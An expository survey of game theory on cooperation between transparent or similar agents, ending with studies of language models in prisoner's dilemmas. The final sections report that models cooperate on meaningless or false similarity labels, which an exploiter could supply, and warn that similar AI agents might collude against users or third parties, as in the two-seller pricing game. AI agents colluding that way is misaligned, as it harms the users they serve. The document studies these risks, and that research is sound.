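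The argument from dispositions also applies to threats. If intending to retaliate would protect a country from nuclear attack, Gauthier's early theory makes it rational to form the intention and to carry it out if deterrence fails. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier counted both assurances and threats of this kind as rational in 1984, but only assurances in 1994. MacIntosh thinks a correct theory would include both. So someone who accepts constrained maximisation because the disposition is beneficial needs to explain why if they reject deterrence, even though a constrained maximiser only withholds cooperation and never has to hurt herself to punish anyone.

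Gauthier eventually gave up trying to start from maximising. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, quotes him calling the orthodox theory of rational choice "mistaken". In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational people should carry out an agreed outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, instead of each looking for the best reply to the others. Parfit's objection to the second step then no longer applies, but Gauthier also no longer offers readers who accept the orthodox theory an argument for leaving it.

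### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Two constrained maximisers face the same circularity as two FairBots. According to the encyclopedia, Nigel Howard avoided this by arranging strategies in levels, with each strategy responding only to those at lower levels. At the third level, one player can imitate the other, who cooperates with an imitator and defects against anyone else. Both get 3, and neither can gain by switching. But two people still have no basis for deciding which of them should be the imitator, or for expecting each other to carry out intentions that are no longer in their own interest.

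The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs to play games including the prisoner's dilemma. In *Artificial Morality*, his "moral robots" compete with amoral ones in a tournament of these games. According to the encyclopedia, he built an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with its own copy and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors.

Danielson himself favours reciprocal cooperation, a strategy that cooperates if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and otherwise defects. A reciprocal cooperator does as well as a constrained maximiser against either of the two conditional types and against defectors. Against an unconditional cooperator it gets 4 by defecting, where a constrained maximiser gets 3. The chapter after Danielson's account of the strategy is titled "A Moral Monster?" PrudentBot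 later made the same gain against unconditional cooperators using proofs.

A person who tried this would need to be a better judge of character than a constrained maximiser. You would have to see both that Alice will cooperate with you and whether she would still do so if you defected. As in PrudentBot's case, defecting is worthwhile only if you are more than two thirds sure that she would still cooperate.

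### Players who expect a change of mind to show

Gauthier's translucent people reveal a lasting disposition. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass suggested that people may also worry about revealing a sudden change of plan. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, so if you intend to cooperate but switch to defecting, your beliefs about the other player don't change. Halpern and Pass's translucent players can change their beliefs depending on which switch they consider, because the other player might notice it.

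Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply this to the prisoner's dilemma. They consider a player who intends to cooperate and has two beliefs:

- The other player will cooperate with probability β.
- If I change my mind and decide to defect, the other player will notice with probability α, and will then defect too.

Capraro and Halpern (2018) show in the full version that deciding to defect lowers the expected chance of cooperation from β to (1 − α)β. In the common table, cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 3β, and defecting has one of 1 + 3(1 − α)β. Cooperating is at least as good when αβ is at least one third. In general, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, the condition is αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

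This is the one-third rule again, with αβ as the degree of dependence. Suppose you are 80% sure that the other player will cooperate. If you think there's an even chance that they would notice a change of mind, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.2. If you think that chance is 30%, cooperating is still worth 2.4, but defecting is worth 2.68. If you think the other player is less than one third likely to cooperate, defecting is worth more at any level of translucency.

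A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because a guilty look can cause the other player to defect. Capraro and Halpern call this "punishing" the planned defection, but it isn't retaliation, because the opponent would be responding to an intention before anyone has defected. They also mention the worry that people in your social group will find out and think worse of you. That is ordinary deterrence, because the loss of reputation comes after the defection and is caused by it.

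### What the model recovers

In most experiments, people play anonymously through computers, so they can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern respond that people bring their beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where these beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". The model can therefore explain why participants cooperate, but it doesn't show that they are right to, since each of them gives up 1 for nothing if α is really zero.

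Capraro and Halpern test the idea against six regularities from earlier experiments on four games.

| Game | What the players do | How cooperation varies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Pay a cost to give the other player a benefit, or don't | Rises with the benefit, falls with the cost |
| Public goods game | Put money into a pot, which grows and then pays everyone equally | Rises with the return on each dollar and with the number of players |
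| Bertrand competition | Name a price for the same product; the cheapest firm makes the sale | Falls with the number of firms and with the minimum price |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim compensation for identical luggage; the lower claimant gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty | Falls with the size of the bonus and penalty |

They derive a condition for cooperation in each game and assume that the population includes people with every combination of α and β, so more people cooperate when the condition is easier to meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, raising the benefit from 3 to 10 lowers the required αβ from one third to one tenth. If α and β were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the share of people meeting the condition would rise from about 30% to 67%.

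The model correctly predicts that larger groups cooperate more in the public goods game and less in Bertrand competition. In the public goods game, each extra player is another person who might stop contributing after noticing that you have changed your mind. If each dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to every player and αβ is 0.2, contributing pays in groups of seven or more. In Bertrand competition, charging the high price earns nothing unless every other firm does the same. If each rival does so with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 90% with one rival and about 66% with four.

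Several other models miss at least one of the six regularities. One popular model, in which people make mistakes but choose better-paying actions more often, predicts at most 50% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although experiments have found close to 80% when the benefit was ten times the cost. But Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, accounts for all six. The regularities therefore can't show that people cooperate because they feel their intentions partly show rather than because they care about others.

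More tellingly, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 63% of people defected in a single prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's choice, and 90% did when they knew it. A translucent player should defect when they know the choice, since nothing they reveal can change it. But an evidential reasoner should defect then too, as in Oesterheld's example of the postal worker. Shafir and Tversky explain the result by "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their thinking influenced the other player's while knowing that it doesn't. This is close to evidential reasoning. Neither translucency nor evidential reasoning accounts for the 10% who cooperated even when they knew the other player's choice.

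The model also assumes that a player already intends to cooperate, which Capraro and Halpern support with experiments in which people cooperated more under time pressure. It doesn't explain where β comes from, though they say that a player may simply expect others to be altruistic or mistaken. It also doesn't cover people who choose something between full cooperation and defection, such as the many who contribute half their money in public goods games.

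Nobody had measured α when Capraro and Halpern wrote, and they call for experiments to test whether people believe they are translucent. The evidence they cite is indirect. Pictures of watching eyes make people give more and litter less, possibly by making them feel more visible. Thomas Gilovich and colleagues found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. That finding supports Capraro and Halpern's argument, which requires only the belief, but it is a problem for Gauthier's, which depends on how often people actually detect each other's intentions.

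## Programs that see only part of each other

CliqueBot and FairBot read the whole text of the other program, while the people in Gauthier's theory see each other's intentions only in part. Programs can also see only part of each other, because their owners may keep the code private or reading it may be impractical. A neural network, for example, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To read another network of the same size, it would need an input as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each program only a single number that measures, with some error, how different the two programs are.

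### Cooperating below a threshold

The rules are the same as in a program game, except that each program receives a number instead of the other's text. The number is the difference between the two programs plus a random error, drawn independently for each program.

The number could come from a mediator who wants the players to cooperate, or the players might know that the same code produced both programs. Researchers have also given similarity signals to language models, as in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).

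The simplest useful program cooperates if its number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. Two such programs differ only in their thresholds, so the natural measure of their difference is the gap between the thresholds. Suppose each error is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0. Each program receives a number between 0 and 1 and cooperates, so Alice and Bob get 3 each. If Alice lowers her threshold to 0.8, the gap becomes 0.2.

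- Bob's program cooperates if 0.2 plus its error is at most 1, which has an 80% chance.
- Alice's program cooperates if 0.2 plus its error is at most 0.8, which has a 60% chance.

Alice gains 0.4 by defecting more often and loses 0.6 because Bob's program also defects more often, so her payoff falls to 2.8. Lowering her threshold makes her own program stricter and also raises the number it receives. It affects Bob's program only through the number, so his chance of cooperating falls half as fast as hers. The degree of dependence is therefore one half, more than the one third that the common table requires.

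The table shows what happens if Bob keeps his threshold at 1.

| Alice's threshold | Alice cooperates | Bob cooperates | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Alice and Bob each do best by matching the other, so thresholds of 1 and 1 are an equilibrium. But unlike FairBot, these programs are exploitable. If Alice chooses 0.5, she always defects and Bob gets less than he would from mutual defection.

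As in other program games, a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because Alice's choice of threshold changes the number that Bob's program receives. Her plans are partly visible, like a translucent player's, but here the measurement ensures this regardless of what she believes.

### How much noise cooperation can survive

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two results about threshold programs. The first assumes that the errors are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and that cooperating gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. There are then two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both thresholds are 0 or lower and both programs always defect. In the other, the thresholds are equal and lie anywhere above 0, up to the maximum error. For instance, if the maximum is 1 and both thresholds are 0.5, each program cooperates half the time and each player gets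 2. Neither player can do better by raising their own threshold, because their program would cooperate as often as before and the other would cooperate less.

A program with a threshold above the maximum error cooperates too readily. If Bob's threshold is 1.5, Alice can set hers to 1. His program still always cooperates, but hers cooperates only half the time, and she gets 3.5.

The second result covers errors with a single most likely value, such as those that follow a bell curve. It assumes that cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up. A pair of thresholds is then an equilibrium if and only if they are equal and no higher than the most likely error. With a bell curve, each program therefore cooperates at most half the time. With the common payoffs, the same kind of calculation allows thresholds up to about 1.7 standard deviations above the average error,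 where each program cooperates about 95% of the time. Full cooperation is impossible if the errors have no upper limit. Only a program that ignored its number would always cooperate, and the other player could then defect against it without penalty.

A larger error doesn't by itself make cooperation harder. If every error is a hundred times as large, the players can multiply their thresholds by a hundred and nothing else changes. This works because a threshold can be any number, so players can always choose thresholds whose difference is large compared with the error. Other kinds of program may not be able to differ by so much.

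Cheating on the measurement is a more serious problem. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to make the other's program receive a 0. If this works with probability *f* and has no effect otherwise, then with the common payoffs, a player who always defects against a program with a threshold of 1 gets 4 with probability *f* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3*f* on average. Cooperation survives as long as *f* is at most two thirds.

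### What one number can enforce

This setting has its own folk theorem. Every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if Alice and Bob have submitted one particular pair of programs and 1 otherwise. These programs keep to the agreement if the measure is 0 and hold the other player to the minimax payoff if it is 1, so the comparison that Tennenholtz's programs make themselves is built into the measure.

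A signal with two values can also support cooperation by ordinary deterrence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a repeated game in which the players see only whether they have made the same move in every round so far. If both cooperate as long as their moves have always matched, and defect permanently after the first mismatch, they are playing grim trigger. Unlike the signal in the one-shot game, which is about the programs, this one is about past actions.

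The folk theorem assumes almost nothing about the measure, so it allows agreements as unfair as those that Tennenholtz's programs can enforce. In the earlier example, Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates 60% of the time. The measure in the proof gives a difference of 0 between their programs, although they behave differently, and a difference of 1 between Alice's program and an exact copy of it, so it does not measure similarity in the ordinary sense.

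Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask what happens with more natural measures. They assume that the game is symmetric and that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from the two players' actions, as in the common table. The players submit threshold programs, which may take any action on either side of the threshold. The measure has to meet three conditions:

- **Copies look most alike.** No program is more likely to get a low number when paired with yours than an exact copy of yours is.
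- **It treats the players equally.** Exchanging the two programs, or the two players who receive the numbers, makes no difference to the probabilities.
- **Looking different reveals nothing.** Whatever a player wants to do, there is a program that does it, or comes as close as you like, while looking as different from the other player's program as any program can.

By the theorem, both players get the same payoff in each of the best equilibria, meaning those for which no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both cooperate with the same probability.

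The unfair agreement shows why. If Alice submits a copy of Bob's program instead, the two programs look at least as similar as before. Under these conditions, a program in equilibrium is at least as cooperative towards similar programs as towards different ones, so both cooperate at least 60% of the time. Alice then gets at least 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, more than the 1.8 she gets from the agreement, so the agreement isn't an equilibrium.

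The theorem shows that observing similarity has an advantage over full access to the code, which leaves players to choose among many unequal agreements. But bad equilibria remain, including mutual defection.

Each condition matters. Suppose one player's reading of the other's program is wrong 10% of the time, so that her program mistakes a copy of itself for a different program and defects. If the other player's reading is perfect, she averages 3.1 and the other player averages 2.7. The worse-informed player does better, and the other can't gain by changing programs.

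The third condition rules out using similarity as a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which one action is generous, one is selfish and one is very bad for the other player. Two programs count as similar if there is any action that both might take. One player submits a program that acts selfishly but penalizes any similar program with the very bad action, rather than just refusing to cooperate. The other player can avoid this penalty only by being generous, and gets −2. Without programs, both would act selfishly and get −1 each.

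### Training networks to recognise their own kind

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether two neural networks could learn to cooperate in a game where even cooperating and defecting are complicated actions. Each action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One such function stands for full cooperation and another for full defection. The closer your function is to full cooperation, the more the other player gets, and the closer it is to full defection, the more you get. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5, so a degree of dependence of one fifth is enough to justify it.

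Each network had 8,964 parameters and received an extra input measuring how much the two networks differed. This input was the average distance between their outputs on a sample of inputs, plus a random error. The networks trained against each other in turns for 1,000 rounds. While one stayed fixed, the other tried 1,000 small adjustments to its parameters and kept only those that raised its own payoff.

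Oesterheld and colleagues ran this 26 times with random starting parameters. The average payoff was −5.26, slightly worse than mutual defection, and in every run at least one player got less than −5. One would expect this, because the best response is to defect if the other network's behaviour doesn't depend on the difference in a useful way, and neither network gains by being the first to respond to the difference.

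They also ran the experiment 28 times with a pretraining stage. Before the two networks met, each trained separately for 100 steps to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each learned to cooperate when its difference from its opponent was small and to defect more as the difference grew. After training against each other, the networks ended in partial cooperation in 26 of the 28 runs. The average payoff was −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the uniqueness theorem.

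The cooperation also seems to be stable. Oesterheld and colleagues tried 10,000 small random changes to each network from the 26 successful runs. They found no change that raised a network's payoff in 25 of those runs, and three that did in the other.

These results are better evidence that networks can maintain this kind of cooperation than that they would discover it. Pretraining teaches the networks to treat copies differently, and they cooperate almost fully when they first meet but less by the end. One likely reason is that their cooperation falls too gradually as the difference between them grows, so a network can become somewhat more selfish without losing much of the other's cooperation. Random opponents are also easy to tell from copies, so a network trained against them may fail to recognise an opponent that has learned to defect but is otherwise similar.

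A learning method that accounts for how the opponent will learn sometimes found cooperation without pretraining, but not reliably. Oesterheld and colleagues tried 128 settings of the method. With each of the two best settings, 12 or 13 of 20 further runs ended with payoffs above that of mutual defection, and the average payoff in those successful runs was only about −4.3.

### Learning when the settings are visible

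Todorov and colleagues study learning in a simpler model where each player chooses a number between −5 and 5, and each player's behaviour depends directly on the other's number. If your number is *x* and the other player's is *y*, you cooperate with probability σ(*x* + γ*y*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ is how strongly your behaviour responds to the other player's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts their number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

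When both numbers are 0, each player cooperates half the time. If you then raise yours by a small amount *h*, your chance of cooperating rises by *h*/4 and the other player's by γ*h*/4. With the common payoffs, the first change lowers your expected payoff by *h*/4 and the second raises it by 3γ*h*/4, which is why learning moves towards cooperation once γ exceeds one third. With these payoffs, the threshold is the same wherever the two numbers are equal. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it rises from one quarter near full defection to three sevenths when both numbers are 0 and two thirds near full cooperation.

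Todorov and colleagues checked the midpoint threshold by simulating learning at 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5, with 20 random starts near the midpoint for each. The switch from defection to cooperation occurred near the predicted value.

Learning can move towards an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. With γ at 0.7 and Hofstadter's payoffs, a player could gain about 1 by moving far away from full cooperation while the other stayed there. The common payoffs have the same problem. Suppose both numbers are 5 and Alice changes hers to −4. Her chance of cooperating falls from almost 100% to 38%, while Bob's falls only to 90%, so she gets 3.3 instead of 3. Bob's drop is about a sixth of hers, far below one third. A player who can choose any number will find this move, but players who only take small steps may never find it. With γ at 1.5 and Hofstadter's payoffs, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

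Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly their behaviour should respond to each other's numbers. Players who started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those whose behaviour at first didn't respond to either player's number did not reliably do so, even though the model allowed it. Visible settings therefore don't solve the problem that Oesterheld and colleagues' untrained networks had, because some dependence usually has to exist before selfish learning will strengthen it.

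### Programs that receive a belief

A number is one kind of partial information. Duclaux and colleagues propose a more general model in which each program receives a belief about the other. The players choose from a fixed list of programs, and a belief assigns a probability to each program on the list. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief Bob's program receives for each program Alice might submit. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the program she submitted, the players are in an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever she submits, it gives Bob's program no information about her choice.

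DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will, needs a small change to work with beliefs. For each program it might be facing, the new version looks for a proof that the other program would cooperate if it knew exactly which program it was facing. The new version adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to facing another program of its own kind and 0.3 to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can be exploited, because it may cooperate with a program that turns out to be DefectBot.

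### Changes that nobody can detect

Partial information doesn't always help. A player has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing the information the other program receives about it. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be a replacement program that takes that action when it receives that belief and gives the other player's program the same belief as the original did.

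Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, programs add nothing. The outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the game without randomising. For the prisoner's dilemma, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. Alice's program receives some belief about Bob's. She can replace it with one that defects on that belief and looks the same to Bob's program.
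3. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Alice now gets 4 instead of 3, so the programs weren't in equilibrium after all.

The same argument works for any outcome in which a player could gain by changing only their own action. But every ordinary equilibrium survives, as it does when programs can read each other in full.

Information about another program helps only if it is tied to what that program will do. Bob's program could learn who wrote Alice's program, and in what language, without being any safer. Biologists and economists have studied a similar case, in which each agent displays a tag unrelated to its strategy. Oesterheld and colleagues note that two players who can see only each other's tags both defect in every equilibrium, since either could change its strategy and keep its tag. Even so, simulated populations with tags sometimes maintain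 some cooperation. A group with one tag happens to cooperate and grows, then defectors with the same tag take it over, but by then another cooperative group may have appeared.

Testing has the same weakness. If Bob's program sees only how Alice's program behaves on a list of test cases, she can change its behaviour in every other case without his program detecting it. The tests protect him only if her program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

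Alice has no such freedom with the threshold programs. Lowering her threshold always widens the gap, which makes Bob's program less likely to cooperate, even though the error can hide the change in any one game.

### How cooperation varied with transparency

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of transparency using the same eight programs and payoffs as their population simulations with readable code. The programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four others that run their opponent against simple test programs.

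They obscured the programs' identities in two ways. In one, a program assigns more probability to programs that behave like its real opponent against the eight programs on the list. In the other, it assigns more probability to programs whose code is similar to the opponent's. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, a signal that always narrowed the choice to four would remove one of three bits, so its transparency would be one third.

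For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest tested transparency, to the nearest hundredth, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Belief based on behaviour | Belief based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also repeated their population simulations at each level of transparency. Populations reached full cooperation only at or above the levels in the table, where all of them did so even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, while at 0.48 every population cooperated fully. Most populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges they kept cycling, with mutual cooperation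 about 20% of the time.

More cautious programs need more transparency because they need a higher probability that their opponent is cooperative. At a caution of 1, they need certainty, so only full transparency is enough, because any blurring leaves some probability on DefectBot.

The switch is sharp partly because of the design. Each opponent always produces the same belief, and all the programs share one level of caution, so a program's response to an opponent changes completely when the belief crosses that level. In the game with a noisy number, the chance of cooperation changes gradually.

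The results also depend on how DupocBot and each of two simulating programs play against each other, which depends on the open question about proof length. The table assumes that proofs of a failed search are too long to find. If they are short enough, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, then disappear until transparency is high. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency supports more cooperation in general. More transparency can expose defections that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also changes what every program receives, and so may change what the cooperative programs do.

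## Language models that are told they are alike or read each other's code

A language model's instructions can include a sentence describing the other player. Many people use the same few models, so a model acting for one person may well meet a copy of itself acting for another. Such copies are closer to the philosophers' psychological twins than any two people are, and researchers can run the game with them as often as they like.

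In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Cooperating lowered a model's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2, instead of the 3 in the common table.

Kundu and colleagues told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In an early version of the prompt, they said only that the two were similar, and the models disagreed about what that meant. In the final version, they explained that the score described how similarly the two reason when they face the same strategic problem. They also told each model that the other agent saw the same score, and instructed it to maximise its own points. They collected ten answers at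 each score, each giving a probability for every action.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows the results as the score rose from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, more gradually |
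| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Ten answers per score is a small sample, but Claude's fall from 70% to zero is too large to be chance. Most of the models were fairly cheap and ran at low reasoning effort, so the strongest models may behave differently.

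### The reasons the models wrote down

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' total payoff was rare. The models had instructions to maximise their own points, so their self-interest is unsurprising, but these results suggest that they cooperated to earn more points rather than out of generosity.

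Many answers contain an explicit calculation. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that the other agent would copy its choice with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 and defecting 1, so Qwen defected. At 60%, Gemini calculated that cooperating was worth 0.2 more than defecting, whatever the other agent did when it wasn't copying.

GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally even at a similarity score of 100%. It argued that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player chooses, so two players who reason alike will both defect. Claude sometimes gave the same argument at 80% and 100%. A believer in dominance can make this reply to Hofstadter's argument. It may explain why Claude stopped cooperating at the highest scores, because greater certainty that the players are alike makes it easier to conclude that both will follow dominance.

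A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. How the models responded to different payoffs is better evidence. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%. When they multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10, which doesn't change the better choice, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

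### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept, the similarity equilibrium. Suppose both players use the same strategy and you are thinking of changing yours. You assume that the other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise carry on as before. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no change would raise your expected payoff. For a Nash equilibrium, you would assume that the other player always carries on as before.

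With the common payoffs, the calculation goes like this:

- If both players cooperate, you get 3. If you switch to defecting, you get 1 with probability *b* and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3*b* on average. Switching doesn't pay if *b* is at least one third.
- If both players defect, you get 1. If you switch to cooperating, you get 3 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise, or 3*b* on average. Switching doesn't pay if *b* is at most one third.

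So mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above one third, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below one third. With the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues used, a player gets 3 − 2*b* for switching to defection, compared with 2 for continuing to cooperate. A player gets 2*b* for switching to cooperation, compared with 1 for continuing to defect, so the threshold is one half.

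The condition 3 ≥ 4 − 3*b* is grim trigger's condition with *b* in place of δ. In one answer, Gemini used grim trigger's formula, (T − R)/(T − P), to find the threshold. But δ is the chance that the other player gets to respond to your defection in a later round, while *b* is the chance that they make the same change now, without seeing yours. A causal decision theorist accepts the argument for grim trigger but rejects the one based on *b*. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models decide, and leave open whether deciding that way is rational.

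In Hofstadter's argument, cooperating required a more than two-thirds chance that the other player would match you. The threshold is lower here because *b* measures the degree of dependence, which is how much the other player's chance of cooperating rises when you cooperate instead of defecting. A player who doesn't match you has made the opposite choice, but one who doesn't follow your change may still happen to make the same choice. A two-thirds chance of a match means a degree of dependence of one third, so the two thresholds are the same rule on different scales.

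| If the other player doesn't follow you, they | Threshold with Kundu and colleagues' payoffs | Threshold with the common payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| carry on regardless | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| do the opposite | 3/4 | 2/3 |

A model told "60% similar" could therefore reasonably cooperate or defect, depending on how it interprets the figure. Most of the models assumed that an agent that didn't follow them would act independently, usually by defecting. But in one answer at 80% similarity, Claude valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, which is correct only if an agent that doesn't follow Claude does the opposite. When Kundu and colleagues raised Gemini's reasoning effort, the model switched sharply from defection to cooperation at 50% similarity, as the similarity equilibrium predicts.

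Two answers from Kimi show that even copies with the same instructions can choose differently. In both, it found that cooperating and defecting were worth the same at a score of 50%. It cooperated in one and defected in the other, where it reasoned that defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong.

### Games with more actions or more players

Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *b*. Kundu and colleagues describe two sellers who each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Suppose *b* is 0.45.

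- If both charge 2, a seller who raises the price to 5 gets 5 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, or 2.25 on average. Raising the price pays.
- If both charge a higher price, a seller who cuts it by 1 gets 1 less with probability 0.45 and 1 more otherwise. Cutting the price gains 0.1 on average.

No price is stable, and Kundu and colleagues prove that choosing prices at random doesn't produce a stable outcome either. When *b* is above two thirds, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5. The sellers cooperate at their customers' expense, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties.

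The models also cooperated less when they played with two others instead of one. In a public goods game, each of three players could put one unit into a pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally. A player who contributes loses 0.5, but gains 0.5 for each other player who also contributes. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when *b* is above one half, just as in the two-player game. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Only Gemini contributed often, at scores of 60% and above.

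Kundu and colleagues point out that with a score of 50%, the chance that both of the others follow is only 25%. That may explain what the models did, but it doesn't justify it, because a contributor benefits from each agent that follows, even if the other doesn't.

### Scores from coin tosses

Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models where the score came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, exam questions, personality tests and a questionnaire about interests, with questions such as how much the respondent would like to drive a bus. The source made little difference to how often the models cooperated, even though some of these seem much more relevant to a prisoner's dilemma than others.

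For two of the sources, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score like this may work "merely as a persuasive label".

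The test was somewhat unfair, because the instructions still stated that the other agent's decision-making was similar to that degree, and a model could reasonably believe its instructions. But an agent that wants to exploit others could make the same false statement, so the result is still a reason for concern.

The wording of the instructions also affected some models' choices. "80% similar" and "20% different" give the same information, but Claude always defected when the instructions described differences, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. The drop in Claude's cooperation at high similarity scores also depended on the wording. When the instructions named a source for the score, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60% upwards.

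### Scores from real answers

To test the effect of realistic similarity scores, Kundu and colleagues gave the five models 150 questions from each of four tests. One score was usually the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. The other was a rating by one of the models, which saw the other's answers and explanations but not its own earlier answers. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma, knowing only their similarity score.

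With these payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The table gives that share for each kind of score.

| Test | Score from matching answers | Score from a model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Expert-level exam | 2% | 62% |

Two models seldom gave the same answer to the exam questions, which are hard enough that models often get them wrong, but they rated each other as very similar. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which was judged, and they fell when the judge saw the answers without the explanations. The models seem to have mistaken a similar style of explanation for similar conclusions. They might still decide alike in a prisoner's dilemma, since matching exam answers, like the ratings, isn't a good test of that.

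### Similarity compared with repetition and contracts

Kundu and colleagues compare these results with an earlier study of four other ways to get language models to cooperate:

- **Contracts** let the players make enforceable commitments or payments.
- **Mediation** lets them hand the decision to a third party on certain conditions.
- **Reputation** shows them how the other player has treated previous partners.
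- **Repetition** has the same players meet again.

Contracts worked best, followed by mediation, reputation and repetition. Scores based on matching answers to the moral or personality questions ranked between contracts and mediation. They achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, which would be an average payoff of 2.44 in the common table. Scores based on the models' own ratings achieved between 40% and 80%. The best were about level with contracts, and the worst did better than repetition. The comparison is rough because the earlier study used somewhat different models.

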